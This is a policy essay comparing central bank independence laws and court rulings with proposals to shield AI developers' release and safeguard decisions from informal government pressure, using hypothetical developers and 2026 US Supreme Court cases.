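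Writers on AI do not appear to have applied the comparison with central banks to developers' own decisions. *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, came fairly close. It proposed an international AI body modelled partly on the Financial Stability Board, but its concern was how governments should coordinate. The parallels with developers are therefore inferences from central bank law.

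### Instructions, tenure and mandate

Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids officials of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks to "seek or take instructions" from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. Under a similar American rule for AI, the two White House offices would have broken the law by asking OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and OpenAI would have broken it by treating the request as an instruction. The ban on obeying would make refusal less hostile, because the company could reply that it has no choice. Government officials could still argue their case, as they can at the ECB, where a representative of the member states' governments may attend the main council and propose a motion but cannot vote.

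The article sets no penalty for a minister who breaks the promise, and European politicians often criticise interest rates in public. The article's strength is that it is hard to repeal, since every member state would have to agree to change the treaty.

The treaty's rules on tenure have more force. National governors serve for at least five years and can challenge a dismissal before the EU's Court of Justice. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office barred the governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties during a bribery investigation. The Court of Justice annulled the ban a year later because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of serious misconduct. A Latvian trial court convicted him of bribery in 2023, so a rule that protects governors from invented charges can also protect one who may deserve dismissal.

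American officials cannot dismiss a developer's staff, but a board could dismiss a cautious safety officer to please those officials. EU privacy law limits similar pressure within companies by barring a firm from telling its data protection officer how to do the job or dismissing the officer for doing it. But that officer only advises and monitors. Giving the same protection to the person who approves a developer's releases would take a central business decision away from the board.

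Central bank laws also set a mandate. The ECB's main objective is stable prices. In Britain the Treasury sets the inflation target, now 2%, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate that should achieve it. Economists call this instrument independence without goal independence. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter to the chancellor. Frontier developers now largely decide both how much risk is acceptable (the goal) and how to limit it (the instrument). On the British model, Congress would decide how much risk is acceptable and protect developers' decisions about how to limit it.

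This kind of independence covers only the protected task. In 2003 the Court of Justice held that the ECB had to accept EU anti-fraud investigators, because its independence did not place it outside EU law. An AI statute could similarly protect a decision to withhold a model without exempting the company from fraud inquiries.

### Britain's published override

Section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury take back control of monetary policy by order. The Treasury must first consult the governor and be satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. It must then put the order before Parliament. Unless both Houses approve it, the order lapses after 28 days, not counting long recesses. Even with approval, it lapses after three months. While the order is in force, the Bank's statutory duty to pursue stable prices does not apply, so the government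 cannot overrule the Bank and then blame it for missing its target.

No government appears to have used the power, probably partly because an order would be public and investors would conclude that ministers no longer trusted the Bank. But ministers also choose the governor and the inflation target, which gives them less visible ways to shape the Bank to their liking.

The rule about responsibility would be useful for AI. Suppose that during an epidemic the health agency insists that Rowan, the imagined supplier, stop its model from refusing to help alter viruses. Under a clause like section 19, the health secretary would have to consult Rowan, sign a public order and persuade Congress to approve it. Officials who believed in the order could still issue it, but the clause could make the government, instead of Rowan, pay for any harm caused by the change.

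Section 19 leaves the final decision to politicians, whereas a judge would review the temporary security holds. Leaving it to politicians works best where the legislature is willing to refuse the government. A British government normally controls the House of Commons, so the need for parliamentary approval makes ministers explain their decisions more than it restrains them.

### Independence on paper and in practice

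Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti tested whether central bank laws matter in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). They scored the laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 on 16 points, including how governors lose office, who settles disputes over policy and how much the bank may lend to the government. They also counted how often each bank changed its governor. Stronger legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing countries, where frequent changes of governor were associated with higher inflation. Argentina replaced its governor almost once a year on average, regardless of the term set in law.

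Turnover is an imperfect measure of independence. A government may dismiss a governor because inflation is high, in which case the inflation causes the turnover. And a governor who always obeys the government may keep the job for decades. Even among industrial countries, Japan combined one of the lowest scores for legal independence with low inflation.

Turkey shows how quickly practice can depart from the law. A 2001 reform gave its central bank independence in setting rates. In 2018 President Erdoğan gained the power to appoint and dismiss governors by decree, and he removed three between July 2019 and March 2021. He dismissed the last, Naci Ağbal, two days after a large rate rise. Inflation passed 80% in 2022. The falling lira and world energy prices contributed, but the bank had been cutting rates while inflation was rising.

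Counting dismissals misses cases where political pressure succeeds without one. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021), Carola Binder searched analysts' country reports on 118 central banks, starting in 2010, for accounts of governments pressing them to change policy. On average, about one bank in ten was under such pressure, nearly always to loosen policy. Some of these banks had strong legal protection. Inflation tended to be higher where there was pressure. Her method can only find pressure that outsiders noticed, so the true figure is presumably higher.

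*Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2024) counts presidents' personal contacts with Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. President Nixon, who wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election, had about 160, while President Clinton had six. Drechsel estimates that six months of pressure at half Nixon's level would raise US prices by about 7% over the following decade. The estimate depends heavily on data from one president, and a contact is not necessarily a threat. The study was possible only because archives had kept the presidents' schedules. A log of officials' requests to AI developers would give researchers similar evidence sooner.

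Later work has questioned whether the laws cause low inflation. Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that where banks and investors strongly oppose inflation, they secure both an independent central bank and the policies that keep prices stable. Campillo and Miron, in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), found that legal independence explained little after controlling for factors such as openness to trade. But Garriga and Rodriguez (2020) studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found lower inflation where legal independence was greater, especially in more democratic countries.

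*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), by Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, offers a way to reconcile some of these results. It found that independence reforms reduced inflation most in countries with moderate constraints on politicians. Rulers ignored the law where constraints were weak, and policy was already fairly good where constraints were strong. If the same holds for AI, a statute would achieve most in a country where officials are tempted to interfere but courts can still stop them. The United States in 2026 arguably fits that description, as Anthropic's partial success in court suggests.

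### What the Supreme Court decided about dismissals

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases on whether Congress can protect officials from dismissal by the president. One of them, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). By statute, the president could remove FTC members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members for being out of step with his administration's priorities.

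The court held, by six votes to three, that the protection was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Courts had at first applied that precedent broadly to multi-member boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Under the new rule, an agency that carries out an act of Congress against private parties exercises executive power, and the president must be able to dismiss the people who run it. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) criticises this definition of executive power for being about as broad as one could imagine.

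The ruling largely precludes an AI agency that can block models and whose head the president cannot fire. Federal judges keep their life tenure, which strengthens the case for having a court decide on suspensions. An office that only tests models and publishes the results might also be easier to protect. The majority noted that an earlier case had distinguished the power to sue from powers of "an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress legislate. The majority did not decide how much protection such an office could have.

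*Slaughter* does not stop Congress from protecting a private developer. A company that decides whether to sell its own model is not enforcing federal law. Congress can also amend the statutes behind the export and procurement powers that officials used in 2026. A president might still claim some constitutional military or foreign affairs powers that no statute can remove.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve by five votes to four. Fed governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 an official used social media to accuse Governor Lisa Cook of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed, which she denies. Trump announced her dismissal five days later. The majority refused to let him remove her while her lawsuit continued. It held that courts may review whether there is cause. The threshold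 for cause is substantial, and depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to her duties. Cook was also entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, and Trump's post demanding that she resign immediately did not meet that standard.

The majority based the exception on the long history of independent central banking. Talking Points Memo reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in dissent, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" An AI regulator has no such history of independence. Congress could not easily solve this by placing an AI regulator inside the Fed, because the majority declined to endorse giving the Fed new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy.

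The majority in *Cook* held that Cook was entitled to a hearing even though it might not have changed Trump's mind. That holding would have helped Anthropic. In September the D.C. Circuit excused the Pentagon's failure to hear Anthropic first on much the same ground that the justices had rejected. Judge Katsas, who wrote that opinion, had earlier dissented when his court let Cook stay in office. The two cases involve different statutes, and Cook's right came from the fixed term that Congress had given her. A statute for developers could remove the doubt by providing that a restriction imposed without the required hearing has no effect.

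### A second attempt, and pressure by other means

The ruling on Cook left the president free to try again to fire her, with proper notice. In October he created a committee of three of his own officials to investigate her (The Straits Times, *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*). Her lawyer objects that one member, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett, has prejudged the case. The lawyer also told the White House that she would have to hand over documents at once but would see its evidence only seven days before the hearing (CBS News, *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*). In November she refused to attend, although the committee had warned that it might hold her absence against her (Los Angeles Times, *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). The hearing is due on 14 December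 (Ballard Spahr, *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook*, 2026).

A right to a hearing may therefore only delay a dismissal. The delay has still been valuable because the courts kept Cook in office while they considered the case, and she has continued to vote for more than 15 months. The Fed raised rates in September although Trump wanted them lower. Anthropic and its customers had no equivalent protection when Fable 5 went off the market in June. For a developer, the right to keep a model available during the case may matter more than the standard the court applies.

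Rules about dismissal also don't protect against other kinds of threat. In January 2026 the Justice Department served grand jury subpoenas on the Fed over Senate testimony by its chair, Jerome Powell, about building renovations. In a statement printed in The Nation (Thailand)'s *Powell says DOJ threat aims to pressure Fed on rates* (2026), Powell called the renovations a pretext and said the threat of charges came from the Fed's refusal to follow the president's preferences on interest rates. The White House said Trump had not ordered the investigation.

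The Fed had defenders that few companies could count on. Former Fed chairs from both parties protested, and Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, promised to oppose any new nominee to the Fed (KZTV, *DOJ launches investigation into Fed Chair Powell amid tensions with Trump*, 2026). The dollar fell and gold reached a record price (Business Standard, *US Fed faces criminal probe as Powell links move to Trump*, 2026). In September the Fed's watchdog criticised how the Fed had managed the renovations but found no illegal conduct (Parks and Halaschak, *Federal Reserve watchdog finds no illegal conduct from Powell renovations*, 2026). Two days later the attorney general said the Justice Department would not reopen the criminal case (Brown, *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell*, 2026).

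An AI developer in Powell's position would have less reason to speak out. It could lose contracts, and investors who hear of a criminal investigation may sell its shares instead of defending it. Unlike the Fed, it also has competitors, which might gain from its trouble.

### How far a developer resembles a central bank

The most obvious difference is that a modern central bank is a public institution with public duties, while a frontier developer is a private company that makes money from the decisions a statute would protect. But the history in *Cook* makes this difference less decisive than it seems. Private stockholders chose the directors who ran the First Bank of the United States, founded in 1791. Alexander Hamilton thought private direction was essential because a government short of money would be tempted to misuse a bank it controlled.

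Hamilton could rely on the stockholders because they would lose money if the bank ruined the currency. An AI developer's shareholders have weaker reasons for caution, because they profit from an early launch and strangers may bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. The government also kept some control over the early banks. It owned part of the First Bank, whose charter Congress allowed to expire after 20 years, and the president appointed five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. In 1832 President Jackson vetoed a bill to extend the Second Bank's charter, complaining that it would "make the rich richer". Many voters also saw the bank as serving its owners, and its legal independence did not protect it.

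Central bank theory supports protecting a developer that withholds a model or keeps a safeguard much better than it supports protecting one that releases a model. The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a government should hand monetary policy to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does, to offset its own short-term temptations. Rowan resembles that person because it wants to keep a safeguard that its customer wants removed. Larch has the short-term temptation itself, since it wants to launch its factory model while an official asks for delay. It would have to rely on other arguments, such as predictability and the danger of favouritism.

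Results are also harder to judge in AI than in monetary policy. Statistics offices publish inflation every month, so the public soon learns when a central bank is failing. A developer that has gone five years without a catastrophe may have been careful or lucky. A central bank also usually has time to correct a mistake, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

### Who would answer for the decision?

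These differences make the case against independence stronger for developers than for central banks. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. Decisions that expose the public to serious harm should be answerable to the public.
2. In a democracy, elected officials and their appointees are the main people who make them answerable.
3. Statutory independence stops those officials from directing the decisions.
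4. Nothing else makes a developer answerable enough, because the public did not choose its executives and they profit from the result.

It would follow that Congress should not make these decisions independent.

It is hard to dispute that decisions about serious risks to the public should be answerable to the public. The *Slaughter* majority supports the claim about elected officials, writing that when officials use power well, "the people know whom to thank", and otherwise they know whom to fire. But voters can do this only if they know who made the decision. An informal request like the one about GPT-5.6 obscures that, so it fails the majority's own test. A published override would meet the test because an official would have to sign the order.

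Statutory independence would stop officials from directing individual decisions, but Congress, which is also elected, could still write rules for all developers, and courts could still enforce them. The loss of democratic control would therefore be smaller than the argument implies, although it would be real in an emergency that the rules did not foresee.

The most persuasive claim is that nothing besides government direction makes a developer answerable. The president nominates the Fed's governors, the Senate confirms them and Congress questions them, while a developer's executives answer mainly to directors and investors. *Slaughter* also warns that officials who escape the president's control often become more subservient to Congress. A developer freed from officials' control could similarly become more subservient to its investors.

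The best reply is to protect a developer only while it meets conditions that serve some of the same purposes as public appointment. Before launch, Larch would have to publish which dangerous abilities it tests for and what results would stop a release, and its thresholds would have to meet a minimum set by Congress. It would have to report its test results and any serious incidents, and explain departures from its plan, as the governor of the Bank of England must explain missing the inflation target. It would also remain liable for harm and need enough insurance or capital to pay for it. Liability would give Larch's shareholders a motive closer to the one Hamilton relied on.

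If Larch's model met the published thresholds, an official who asked for a delay would have to use the override or accept a refusal. If Larch hid a failed test, it would lose its protection for that model, and officials could use their ordinary powers. A judge should decide whether Larch had broken a condition, because otherwise an official could use a trivial fault in a report to regain control of the launch.

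These conditions would address much of the objection, but not all of it. Liability does little when the damage exceeds what a company can pay, and payment cannot undo deaths. Reports would be unreliable if the tests behind them were poor. The minimum thresholds would also become outdated, and Congress could not rewrite them every few months. An agency could update them by published rule, much as the British Treasury resets the Bank's target, but after *Slaughter* the president would control that agency. He could use it to tighten or loosen the standard for every developer, though the statute would bar him from applying a different standard to Larch alone. A company that objected to the rule could challenge it in court.
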